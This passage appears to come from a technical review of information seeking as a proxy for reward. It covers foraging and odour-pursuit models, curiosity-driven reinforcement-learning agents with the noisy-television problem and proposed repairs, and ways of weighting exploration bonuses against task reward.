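The information maximiser does best when the food moves most randomly, because seeking certainty then sacrifices less chance of catching the food. A creature that knows where the food is can jump to the food's last site and catch it with probability 1 − 2x, or stand beside that site and catch it with probability x. Standing beside the site therefore lowers the probability of a catch by 1 − 3x, which is 0.22 at x = 0.26 but only 0.01 at x = 0.33.

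As x rises, the hybrid also loses more time to uncertainty about where the food is. When it jumps at the food and misses, the food could be one site to the left or one to the right. By the next step the food could be at any of five sites. To be sure of locating it, the hybrid has to land at one end of the five, where it catches the food with probability x/2. At x = 0.26 it succeeds in 48% of its jumps at the food and 13% of these recovery steps. Since 52% of the jumps lead to a recovery step, it is on the food for (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.13)/1.52 = 36% of the time. At x = 0.33 only 34% of the jumps succeed and 66% lead to a recovery step, so the hybrid is on the food for only 27% of the time.

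After a miss, the maximum-likelihood creature jumps to the middle of the five sites, which has probability x, while each of its neighbours has probability (1 − 2x)/2. This leaves the creature uncertain about where the food is but gives it a better chance of eating now. The middle site is the most likely one only if x is above 1/4, so the paper starts its range of x there. The range ends at 1/3 because above that value the food is more likely to be on a given side of its last site than on the site itself. All three strategies then make the same moves, and information and food no longer conflict.

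The size of the cost also depends on how the food is spread out. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas tried four shapes, including the catch-only predator, and widened the range of x down to 0.1. Each time the hybrid did best at low x, maximum likelihood in the middle and the information maximiser at high x, but the crossover points varied widely. If the food at distance d from the peak is 25 − d² out to five sites, a site next to the peak has almost as much food as the peak itself. By the paper's formulas, the information maximiser then already leads at x = 0.26, with 23.5 units per step against 23.0 for maximum likelihood and 22.8 for the hybrid. Other shapes can change the order. With 5 units at the peak, 4 one site away, 1 two sites away and none beyond, the information maximiser loses to maximum likelihood even at x = 1/3, because it spends a third of its time two sites away.

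Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas do not think a more realistic model would rescue the strong hypothesis, since the information maximiser already moves without penalty, measures exactly and knows all the rules. A penalty for movement would barely change how it compares with maximum likelihood, because at x = 0.26 the two move 0.52 and 0.49 sites per step, but it would hurt the hybrid, which moves 1.03. They also expect imperfect knowledge of the world to weaken the information maximiser. This is less obvious, because Heinonen and colleagues found information seeking comparatively robust when an odour searcher's model was wrong. Even if a more realistic model favoured the information maximiser, the counterexample to the strong hypothesis would remain logically valid. The paper does not settle which strategy would gather the most food.

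### Steadier rewards from information

*Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable picture of information seeking. In its task, a forager chooses between two patches, one of which is better at any given time. At each step the forager either takes a noisy look, which points to the better patch 75% of the time, or picks a patch and wins or loses 100 points. A pick wins with probability q at the better patch and 1 − q at the worse one. After each pick the patches may swap roles.

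One forager maximised total reward and the other maximised total information gain. Both updated their beliefs in the same way and planned over ten time steps, so any difference in their results comes from what they maximised.

Picking a patch in this task also gives the forager information, because the payoff is evidence of which patch is better. If the patches rarely swap and the payoffs are reliable, the forager learns more from picking than from looking. The information maximiser then picks at every step, as the reward maximiser does, so using information gain as a proxy loses no reward. In the ring world, by contrast, a creature that knows where the food is learns less by jumping to the most rewarding site than by standing beside it.

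In most other conditions, the reward maximiser earned more on average, by roughly 25 to 33% of the reward for one correct pick. This is unsurprising, since it maximises average reward. But the information maximiser's earnings varied less from run to run, and its ratio of average reward to standard deviation was higher across a broad range of conditions. This steadiness would matter to an animal that dies after one bad day, so for that animal average reward is an imperfect proxy too.

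The information maximiser even earned more on average in highly changeable or unreliable conditions when both foragers heavily discounted the future. However, a reward maximiser that ignores the future entirely never looks, because looking brings no immediate reward. The result shows that information is a better target than immediate reward in these conditions, but it isn't evidence against maximising reward with proper planning.

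### Chasing a moving odour

The ring world also leaves out much of what makes real pursuit hard. Its creature always knows the distance to the food and can cross the ring in one jump. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas suggested studying a randomly moving source of a diffusing signal in two dimensions. Carbone, Piro and colleagues published such a study, *Olfactory pursuit*, in April 2026.

Their searcher and target both move one cell per step on a 51 by 51 grid. The target keeps going in one direction for a while, then stops and picks a new one. The main variable is the target's persistence time, the average length of a straight run. At each step, the searcher detects odour with a probability that depends on its current distance from the target. It catches the target by reaching the target's cell or one of the eight around it.

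The searcher's belief covers both the target's position and its velocity. At each step, the searcher shifts the belief to account for how the target might have moved, makes its own move, and then uses Bayes' rule to update the belief with what it smells. Infotaxis applies directly to this joint belief. Carbone and colleagues compared infotaxis with a near-optimal policy computed by SARSOP and with a random walk that ignores odour, averaging search times over 10,000 searches.

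At short persistence times the target turns so often that it hardly leaves its starting area, and infotaxis was only slightly slower than the near-optimal policy. At long persistence times infotaxis lost track of the target and did about as badly as the random walk. The near-optimal policy did worst at intermediate persistence times and improved at longer ones, because a target that moves in nearly straight lines is easier to intercept. The grid wraps round at its edges, so a target that keeps going straight eventually comes back, which probably makes interception easier than in open space. As in the ring world, information seeking does worst relative to the alternatives when the target is predictable.

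Speed explains much of the failure. A searcher that follows a target moving straight away from it at the same speed never closes the gap. The searcher has to predict where the target is heading and intercept it, but entropy doesn't measure whether the searcher is in the target's path. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), a study of fixed sources, had already described infotaxis as often too cautious. The chance of finding the source on the next step is usually small, so the value of exploring largely determines which move the searcher chooses.

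Unlike the ring-world creature, the infotactic searcher loses track of its target. The comparison of search times doesn't show whether it lost the target because it sought information or because it looked only one step ahead.

### Mixing information with time to capture

Carbone and colleagues propose a repair that adds a second term to the objective. They first solve an easier problem, in which the searcher knows the target's position and velocity. The Bellman equation for this problem gives a value Q to each move in each situation. Capture is worth 1, and the value shrinks by 5% for every step of delay, so Q is high when the move leads to an early capture. They compute these values in advance for each persistence time.

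During the search, the searcher averages Q over its belief b, which gives a greedy score for each move a:

Q_greedy(a) = Σ b(position, velocity) · Q(position, velocity, a)

It also computes H(a), the expected entropy of the belief after the move, and picks the move with the highest value of

w · Q_greedy(a) − (1 − w) · H(a)

With w = 0 this is infotaxis, and with w = 1 the searcher pursues only capture. The greedy score assumes that the searcher will know the target's state from the next step onwards, so on its own it never rewards a move just for the information it brings. The entropy term adds that reward. Carbone and colleagues trace the combination to a 1996 paper on robot navigation, and *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* describes space-aware infotaxis as essentially the same kind of mixture for a fixed source.

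At a persistence time of 25 steps, the best weight was 0.9, which improved the average search time by about 70% compared with infotaxis. The searcher did worse with w = 1, which ignores information entirely. The two terms have different units, so a weight of 0.9 doesn't give capture nine times the influence of information. Q lies between 0 and 1, while entropy on this grid can exceed 13 bits. At this weight, catching the target in five steps instead of six counts as much as reducing entropy by roughly a third of a bit.

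The best weight was lower for targets that turned often, and for these the mixture improved only slightly on infotaxis. The searcher moved in the outward spirals typical of infotaxis when the target's persistence time was short, and chased the target directly when it was long. With the best weight for each persistence time, the mixture stayed close to the near-optimal policy, except for a noticeable gap at about five steps. However, Carbone and colleagues found each weight by running simulations with that same kind of target. A searcher that didn't know how persistent its target was would have to estimate this before choosing a weight.

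### Tests with a wrong model

So far the searcher had a correct model of both the target and the odour. Carbone and colleagues then simulated a harder test, in which the target moved continuously in any direction and released individual odour particles that drifted at random. The target therefore left a trail, and a detection could point to where it had been. The searcher still assumed that odour spreads instantly and that the target hops between cells.

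In these conditions, the mixture improved on infotaxis by about 25% when the target's runs weren't too long. The best weight was around 0.5, and nearby weights did almost as well, so Carbone and colleagues conclude that the weight doesn't need fine tuning. That conclusion holds for the harder test, but the simpler model with long runs had a pronounced minimum at a weight of 0.9.

At long persistence times both methods fell back towards the level of random search. Carbone and colleagues blame this mainly on the searcher's model of motion. When they map a steady diagonal path onto the grid, the target seems to jump diagonally once, pause, jump three times and pause again. The model uses only the last step, so the searcher treats each pause as a possible change of direction and underestimates how predictable the target is. A model that used more past steps might help, but they did not build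 one. The large gain at long persistence in the simpler setting therefore depends on the searcher being able to recognise a straight path.

Carbone and colleagues also made the target faster relative to the spread of its odour, which makes the searcher's assumption about detections less accurate. Searches took longer, though not by much at moderate speeds, and the mixture kept roughly the same relative advantage over infotaxis. They have yet to test the mixture in fully simulated turbulence, or against prey that notices its pursuer and tries to escape.

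## Curiosity agents and the noisy television

The searchers and foragers so far had a model of their world and could calculate information gain from it. An agent that learns to play a video game from the screen has to learn what its actions do, so it trains a neural network to predict the next screen. Its uncertainty is about the network's weights, and the exact information gain over so many weights is generally intractable. Many curiosity agents therefore use an estimate that takes less computation. Their reward is prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual next observation. Prediction error is a proxy for information gain, which is itself a proxy for the goal, so the agent's target can diverge from the designer's aim at either step.

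Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define this reward as

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

The reward is high when the network gave a low probability to what then happened. In practice, the reward is the squared distance between the forecast and the observation, which is equivalent if forecast errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. This is an exploration bonus, a reward that an agent gives itself for novelty, surprise or learning. The bonus should lead the agent to unfamiliar places, because the agent's forecasts are poor there. As the network learns, the error falls and the agent moves on.

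### A fair coin

Suppose an agent can flip a fair coin as often as it likes. It doesn't know the coin's bias and starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each flip brings some surprise and some information about the bias. The table compares the two amounts for an agent that has seen equal numbers of heads and tails.

| Flips so far | Chance that the next forecast is wrong | Surprise at the next flip | Expected information gain about the bias |
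|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.279 bits |
| 10 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

The forecast stays wrong half the time, however well the agent knows the coin's bias. Over the first thousand flips, the agent collects about 1,000 bits of surprise but only about 4 bits of information about the bias. An agent that maximises prediction error therefore has no reason to stop flipping, and it will prefer the coin to anything it has already learned to predict. One that maximises information gain will soon leave the coin for almost anything else it can still learn about.

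Researchers call such a source a noisy television, after an imagined agent that sits watching static. The television supplies endless unpredictable observations that teach the agent nothing. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, explain its attraction with a standard breakdown of the expected squared error:

total error = noise + bias + variance

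Noise is randomness in the world. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the network's predictions over many possible training sets, because the network fits the truth poorly. Variance is the error that comes from the limited data the network happens to have seen, and it shrinks with experience. A curious agent should look for high variance, but it observes only the total error. Once it forecasts heads with probability ½, all of its error on the coin is noise.

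This can happen even when the world isn't random. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple network or a hidden part of the scene can make observations just as unpredictable for the agent.

### Two ways to filter observations

Inverse-dynamics curiosity, which dates from 2017, tries to remove irrelevant detail before the agent makes its forecast. One network compresses each observation s into a short list of features, φ(s). Another looks at the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training both networks on this guessing task should leave φ with only those parts of the scene that the agent's actions affect. The agent then forecasts the next features instead of the next pixels. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, give the reward as

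r = ½ ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where f is the forecast and aₜ the action. This should work against a television that plays on its own. If the agent holds the remote control, however, a change on the screen reveals that it pressed the button. The features therefore keep information about the screen, and the next picture is as hard to predict as before.

Random network distillation avoids forecasting altogether. It uses a network f* with random weights that never change, and trains a second network f̂ to reproduce the output of f* on the observations the agent has seen. The reward is the error that remains:

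r = ‖f̂(s) − f*(s)‖²

The gap between f̂ and f* is small for familiar observations and large for new ones. Because f* always gives the same output for the same observation, f̂ can learn to match it even if the agent could not predict which observation would come next. A coin has only two faces, so the reward for watching coin flips soon falls to almost nothing. A television with a practically unlimited supply of pictures is harder to escape, because nearly every picture is new. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that this is why the method got stuck in their own tests, although earlier work had shown it avoiding such traps.

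### Playing games without the score

Rewarding prediction error can still work very well. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only to evaluate them. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, a reward of +1 for every moment the player stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

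Forecasting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Agents that forecast inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that forecast the output of a fixed random network did so in 70%. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies eventually grew long enough to break the emulator.

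In Breakout, the player scores each time the ball hits a brick, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which a curiosity agent has seen many times and can predict, so it learns to stay alive.

Burda and colleagues suggest a more general explanation. Game designers guide players through a sequence of new challenges, so seeking novelty often leads to points. The agent's success therefore depends partly on how the games were designed. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, exploring had little to do with scoring or the agent explored inefficiently, and the agent did worse than random play. A robot looking for a gas leak has no designer placing new things along its route, so seeking novelty may not lead it to the leak.

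### A television in a maze

The games did not produce a noisy-television effect, so in 2018 Burda and colleagues built a test for it in a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received +1 for reaching the goal and no other task reward. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

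The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents that predicted inverse-dynamics features and agents that predicted random features both learned drastically more slowly, but with enough training some still learned to reach the goal consistently. In the thought experiment, the agent cannot resist the television, whereas in the maze the television only delayed some agents. The task reward may have helped, since an agent that reached the goal a few times had something else to pursue, but Burda and colleagues don't say why some runs recovered.

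The experiment is good evidence against prediction error as a target but provides little evidence about information gain. An agent that keeps changing channels earns a high bonus while learning almost nothing, so the fault is in its estimate of how much it learns. Most proposed fixes therefore try to improve that estimate.

### Measuring the change in belief

The most direct repair is to approximate information gain itself, which VIME had already done two years before the maze experiment. Houthooft and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. After each step, the agent calculates how far the new observation would shift this distribution, and adds the result to the task reward r:

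r′ = r + η · D_KL[q(θ; φ_new) ‖ q(θ; φ_old)]

Here θ stands for the weights, q for the approximate belief about them, and φ for the numbers that describe q (the centre and width of each weight's distribution). D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and η scales the bonus. To reduce computation, Houthooft and colleagues treat the weights as independent and take a single update step. Another flip of the familiar coin would hardly change the belief, so the bonus would be almost zero.

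They tested VIME on three tasks with a reward only for success: getting the car out of the valley, swinging up a pole, and making a simulated running robot move forward. Each comparison used ten runs. VIME reached the goal in most cases, while a bonus based on the same network's prediction error did poorly. In other tasks, adding random noise to the rewards didn't help, so the improvement came from more than extra randomness. VIME also let a two-link swimming robot learn coordinated movement without any reward for moving. Counting visits to each situation would have been infeasible in some tasks. For a walking robot described by 26 numbers, even ten bins per number would require a table of 10²⁶ entries.

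These tests show that information gain can guide exploration better than prediction error, but none included a noisy television, so they don't show that VIME ignores noise in practice. The way VIME scales its bonus could also weaken its resistance to noise. Houthooft and colleagues divide each shift in belief by the typical size of recent shifts, so if all the shifts shrink at the same rate, the bonus doesn't shrink with them. They argue that this is harmless because the differences between observations vanish once the network has learned everything.

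Methods that maintain a belief over a whole model also require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images, according to Hou, An and Du (2025) in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep prediction error but subtract an estimate of the part that no amount of learning can remove. Their network has two outputs for each pixel, a forecast ŝ and a variance σ̂² that estimates how far the actual value will typically be from the forecast. The reward is the average over all pixels of

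(s − ŝ)² − η σ̂²

The network's training loss is the squared error divided by σ̂², plus a term that grows with the logarithm of σ̂². Estimating a high variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so the network should do so only where its forecasts are unreliable. For a coin scored as 0 or 1, the best forecast is ½, the squared error is always ¼ and the variance is also ¼. With η = 1, the reward for another flip is exactly zero.

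In one test, a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error network kept giving larger rewards for the random digits, but the new network learned to reward both equally. In gridworlds with four and six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. A prediction-error agent visited far fewer places as a result, while the agent that subtracted noise was almost unaffected.

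Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation were both vulnerable to this distraction, and noise subtraction performed much better than either. Without the photographs, the two older methods outperformed noise subtraction. Mavor-Parker and colleagues predicted raw pixels in these games, which is a weak starting point with or without the subtraction.

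They set η to 2 in these two games. A random transition whose variance the network estimates perfectly then earns −σ² on average, which gives the agent a reason to avoid randomness rather than just ignore it. This could hurt performance if the way to the goal leads through something unpredictable.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not isolate the noise exactly. Variance estimates are also least reliable for unfamiliar observations, which are the ones a curious agent looks for. When Hou and colleagues repeated the digit test, the rewards for both kinds of transition took about 400 training steps to reach zero. Until then, the rewards differed, so an agent would have preferred the random digits.

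### Rewarding progress

If noise can't be learned, an agent can avoid it by rewarding itself for learning progress, the improvement of its predictions over time. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, this was the first proposed solution to the problem, which Jürgen Schmidhuber put forward in 1991. Hou and colleagues turned the idea into a method called learning progress monitoring. Its reward is

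r = g(o, a) − ε

where ε is the logarithm of the current network's squared error. A second network supplies g(o, a), an estimate of the same quantity for the previous version of the forecasting network, given observation o and action a. If an update reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.2, the agent earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the error on a random picture was 0.4 before the update and is still 0.4 afterwards, it earns nothing. When its forecasts get worse, the reward is negative. Because of the logarithm, halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one.

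Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This lower bound doesn't guarantee that more information always earns more reward, although they call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain. The proof also assumes independent, normally distributed noise, and they say that the case without this assumption is difficult to analyse.

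In the digit test, the rewards for predictable and random transitions both reached zero after about 150 steps. The next test was a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. The learning progress monitoring agent visited 1,434 places on average when one wall displayed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph, the best results of any method tested. In the maze without noise, it visited about 1,269 (calculated from its published average over all three conditions), just behind the best result of 1,276, from a method that rewards observations unlike earlier ones. Oddly, the agent explored more with noise than without, and some of the variation may be due to chance.

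Hou and colleagues also measured exploration in a version of the car-in-a-valley problem. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control let the agent freeze the car and replace the observation with random numbers. The table includes ensemble disagreement, which trains several forecasting networks and rewards the agent where their forecasts differ.

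| Reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |

Learning progress monitoring was the least affected by noise, at the expense of some exploration when there was no noise. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied by nearly 15 percentage points over only five runs. Noise subtraction performed poorly here, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues report a better result in gridworlds, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the task or the method's settings.

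With a task reward added, learning progress monitoring was the best method in four of six Atari comparisons (three games, each with and without noise). Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left it almost unchanged in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most curiosity methods never score, the method achieved a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million.

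### Counting only new information

In May 2026, Joseph and colleagues proposed conditional information gain, which addresses repetition as well as noise. Their agent plans by imagining sequences of 15 steps in a learned model of its world. If it rewards each step separately, it can collect the full bonus repeatedly for the same uncertain junction in a maze, even though a second visit would teach it little new.

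The method starts from ensemble disagreement. Five networks with different starting weights learn to predict the next state. They should all settle on the same average for a coin flip or a random picture, so their disagreement about it disappears. Where they have too little data, they continue to differ. The reward for step t of an imagined sequence is

rₜ = log(Kₜₜ + σ²d − kᵀK̃⁻¹k)

Kₜₜ is the disagreement at step t, and σ²d is the estimated noise (σ² for each of d dimensions). The last term removes the disagreement that earlier steps in the same sequence already account for. In that term, k measures how closely the disagreement at step t matches the disagreement at each earlier step, and K̃ contains the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with the noise added.

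Suppose the noise is 1 and the networks' disagreement at the first step is 9, so the reward for that step is log 10. If the networks disagree in exactly the same way at the second step, the reward is only log(10 − 81/10) = log 1.9. If they disagree to the same extent but about something unrelated, the reward is log 10 again.

Joseph and colleagues compared conditional information gain with six other methods on twelve tasks, including five with a noisy television that the agent could trigger. All the agents used the same underlying system and never saw a task reward. In the gridworld tasks, the researchers counted how often each agent solved the task anyway. When the agent could press a button to produce random colours, five of the six other methods, including inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation, dropped to almost no successes. Only plain ensemble disagreement and conditional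 information gain still succeeded regularly, and conditional information gain did better in all three noisy gridworlds.

Conditional information gain also accumulated about ten times as many successes as plain disagreement in a noise-free task with seven connected rooms. Over all twelve tasks it had the highest aggregate score, and its estimated chance of outscoring any given rival on a randomly chosen task was above 0.79. Visiting many different places doesn't fully explain these results, because one rival spread its visits more evenly in every gridworld task but had among the fewest successes. Joseph and colleagues conclude that reducing uncertainty about how the world works was a better guide to success in those tasks than visiting more places.

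Even so, simpler methods sometimes did better. In a noise-free maze with locked doors and hidden keys, a method that rewards spreading out over many different states had about twice as many successes. In a noisy button puzzle, another rival method did better for reasons that Joseph and colleagues can't explain. They also tested only short imagined sequences. The computation needed for the correction grows with the cube of the sequence length, so the method could become impractical over hundreds of steps.

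The method only approximates information gain. With only five networks, one observation can show which fits best, and a strict calculation would then leave almost nothing to reward. To avoid this, Joseph and colleagues reduce each comparison between steps to a single number, but the score is then no longer a formal bound on the information gained. Their claim that ensembles are immune to noise "by construction" also seems too strong. Plain disagreement lost coverage when Joseph and colleagues added noise to a maze for a four-legged robot, and it lost a third of its coverage in Hou and colleagues' car problem. Noise stops causing disagreement only once the networks have settled on the same average, which takes time.

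### What a perfect estimator would leave

An agent that could calculate information gain exactly would have no trouble with the coin or the random television. It would watch only while it was still learning how the pictures varied. But filtering out noise doesn't necessarily bring an agent closer to completing its task, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues found in the Atari game Bank Heist.

In this game, the player drives through a maze to rob banks while avoiding the police. Each time the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An inverse-dynamics agent trained only on curiosity learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks or the explosions. It covered much less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted the noise to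 get a better estimate of information gain, the agent explored more of the maze but scored poorly, since the game awards no points for exploring. The first agent's high score was an accident of the game's rules, so scores are also a doubtful measure of exploration in Burda and colleagues' Atari results.

If the television in the nine-room maze plays a long recorded series in a fixed order, the agent can learn to predict every scene, so each one carries real information until the agent knows it. If watching yields 2 bits per step and walking down a corridor yields 1, an agent that maximises information gain will watch. None of the four repairs includes a term for whether a fact helps the agent find the exit, so they reward learnable but irrelevant facts as much as useful ones. With a perfect estimator, the distraction would end once the agent could predict the whole series, but if that took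 10,000 steps, the agent would set off for the exit that much later.

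## Exploration bonuses added to a task reward

Houthooft and colleagues added an exploration bonus to a task reward, as did Burda and colleagues in their nine-room maze. At each step such an agent receives

r = r_task + λ · r_bonus

where λ is the weight on the bonus. The agent maximises the sum, and the behaviour with the highest sum may not be the one with the highest task reward.

### Two paths and a weight

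Suppose a maze forks near the start. The left path leads to an exit that gives 10 points of task reward and ends the episode. The right path leads to a room where the agent can collect an exploration bonus of 1 at each of the 50 remaining steps. If the bonus is weighted by λ, going left earns 10 and going right earns 50λ. An agent that knows both paths therefore heads for the exit if λ is below 0.2 and stays in the room if λ is higher.

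Many bonuses fade with repetition. A count-based bonus, for example, is proportional to 1/√N after N visits. If the bonus in the room fades this way from one episode to the next and λ is 1, the agent prefers the room until the 25th visit, when 50/√25 equals the value of the exit. If λ is 2, the agent prefers the room until the 100th visit, so doubling the weight makes the distraction last four times as long. But if the weight is very low, an agent that hasn't found the exit yet may settle for a coin worth 1 point beside the start.

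How quickly an exploration bonus fades also depends on what the agent counts. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares inspecting the world with keeping a random display switched on. Inspection produces at most two nonzero observations, while the display keeps producing different labels, each with its own low count. Over a long enough horizon, the display therefore yields more count-based bonus than inspection.

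A common remedy is to reduce λ during training. Say it falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 episodes. Even if the bonus in the room never fades, λ drops below 0.2 after 80 episodes and the agent leaves for the exit. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) uses such a schedule for an agent that plays a series of K matches and receives a bonus for information gain. In match k the weight is

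β(k) = β_max − (k − 1)/(K − 1) · (β_max − β_min)

so the agent has most reason to investigate in the first match and least in the last. The weakness of a fixed schedule is that it ignores what the agent has found. In the maze, an agent that discovers the exit in its second episode still wastes most of the first 80, and one that would need 150 episodes to discover it loses the bonus too early.

### Bonuses across the Atari games

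Researchers often tuned the bonus's weight on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether bonuses tuned on this game help on other games. They added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and compared them with ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action now and then, on 60 games.

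The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where random network distillation and two count-based bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points each after 200 million frames, far above ε-greedy. But on six other games with sparse rewards, Taïga and colleagues saw no advantage over ε-greedy, which beat the bonuses by a significant margin in Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved a few scores and lowered others by roughly as much. The scores below, from partway through training, show how much the effect varied.

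| Score after 50 million frames | ε-greedy | Count-based bonus (CTS) | Random network distillation | Inverse-dynamics curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,332 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 | 5,840 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 62 | 61 |

Weights chosen for such a hard game might be too high for easy ones, so Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five other games, including Pong and Breakout. They reached the same conclusion. The best weight for the count-based bonus fell to a fifth of its old value. For random network distillation the best weight was unchanged, so the retuning could hardly have changed its results. Longer training didn't help either. With a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell.

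The bonuses may have done badly in some games for reasons other than distracting the agent. Taïga and colleagues suggest that a bonus may be redundant with Rainbow, which already replays rare and important experiences more often. That would explain why a bonus fails to help, but not why it lowers the score in games such as Robotank. They note more generally that a bonus can hurt by skewing the rewards.

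### Constraining the bonus

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested the distraction more directly in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, using a small world much like the forked maze. They placed a goal at the top of the map, where the agent earned +1 for each step it spent there, and scattered red dots along a bottom corridor. The dots moved to new random places in every episode, so they stayed novel. An agent with a random-network bonus did worse than one with the task reward alone, because it kept going to the dots.

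Their repair lets the agent maximise the sum of the two rewards only among policies that lose no task reward:

maximise J_task+bonus(π) subject to J_task(π) = max over π′ of J_task(π′)

J is the expected total reward of a policy. In the forked maze, the agent could still visit the room, but only if it reached the exit in the same episode. Nobody knows the maximum on the right in advance, so Chen and colleagues train a second policy on the task reward alone and use its earnings instead. The first policy then maximises

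(1 + α) · r_task + r_bonus

and α rises whenever this policy earns less task reward than the second one. With an exit worth 10 and a room worth 50, the agent switches to the exit once α exceeds 4. If the bonus policy earns more than its partner, α falls and the agent explores more.

On 61 Atari games, an agent with an ordinary random-network bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring an agent trained on the task reward alone. With the constraint, the chance rose to 65%. The constrained agent also had a 59% chance of outscoring one whose bonus decayed over time. In most games α rose during training, so a decaying bonus is a reasonable default, but in some games α fell. In Carnival, the fall coincided with a late jump in score. Chen and colleagues found that the constraint did not reduce performance in the games where the ordinary bonus had helped.

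The protection depends on how well the second policy performs. If neither policy has found the exit, both earn zero and the constraint is satisfied however the agent spends its time. The method can also suppress exploration too soon. In *MaxInfoRL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) applied the same constraint with a different learning algorithm to simulated control tasks. The weight on the bonus quickly fell to zero, which left the agent too greedy.

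### Abandoned frontiers

A bonus that fades can also lead an agent away from the most promising place to explore. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this detachment and illustrates it with an agent that starts between two mazes. The agent explores part of the west maze and collects the bonus there, then happens to switch to the east maze and explores that. Unexplored rooms remain in the west, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the path to them.

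Suppose the frontier in the west and the first room in the east each offer a bonus of 1, but the frontier is 20 steps away and the room is right beside the agent. If the agent discounts the future by 10% per step, the frontier is worth only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 at the start, so the agent goes east. Once it has finished there, even 0.12 should be enough to bring it back, but by then a neural network trained on the east maze may have forgotten how to get through the west one. The agent would then have to relearn the route without any bonus along it. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes detachment as this combination of a distant bonus and forgetting.

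*Go-Explore* remedies this by keeping an archive of interestingly different places and the ways to reach them. The agent picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then explores from it. Returning first also avoids "derailment", in which exploratory moves divert the agent before it reaches the frontier. Taïga and colleagues cite a score of about 400,000 for this method on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 14,000 for earlier methods that completed the first level. They also warn that published scores come from different training conditions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the archive. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the method, still presents detachment as a hypothesis about why earlier agents failed. Taïga and colleagues' longer runs are partly consistent with it, since agents stopped making progress and their bonuses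 may have collapsed.

### Information gain as the bonus

*MaxInfoRL* uses information gain itself as the bonus. Sukhija and colleagues estimate it from ensemble disagreement, using networks that predict the task reward as well as the next state:

I(s, a) = Σ log(1 + σⱼ²/σ²)

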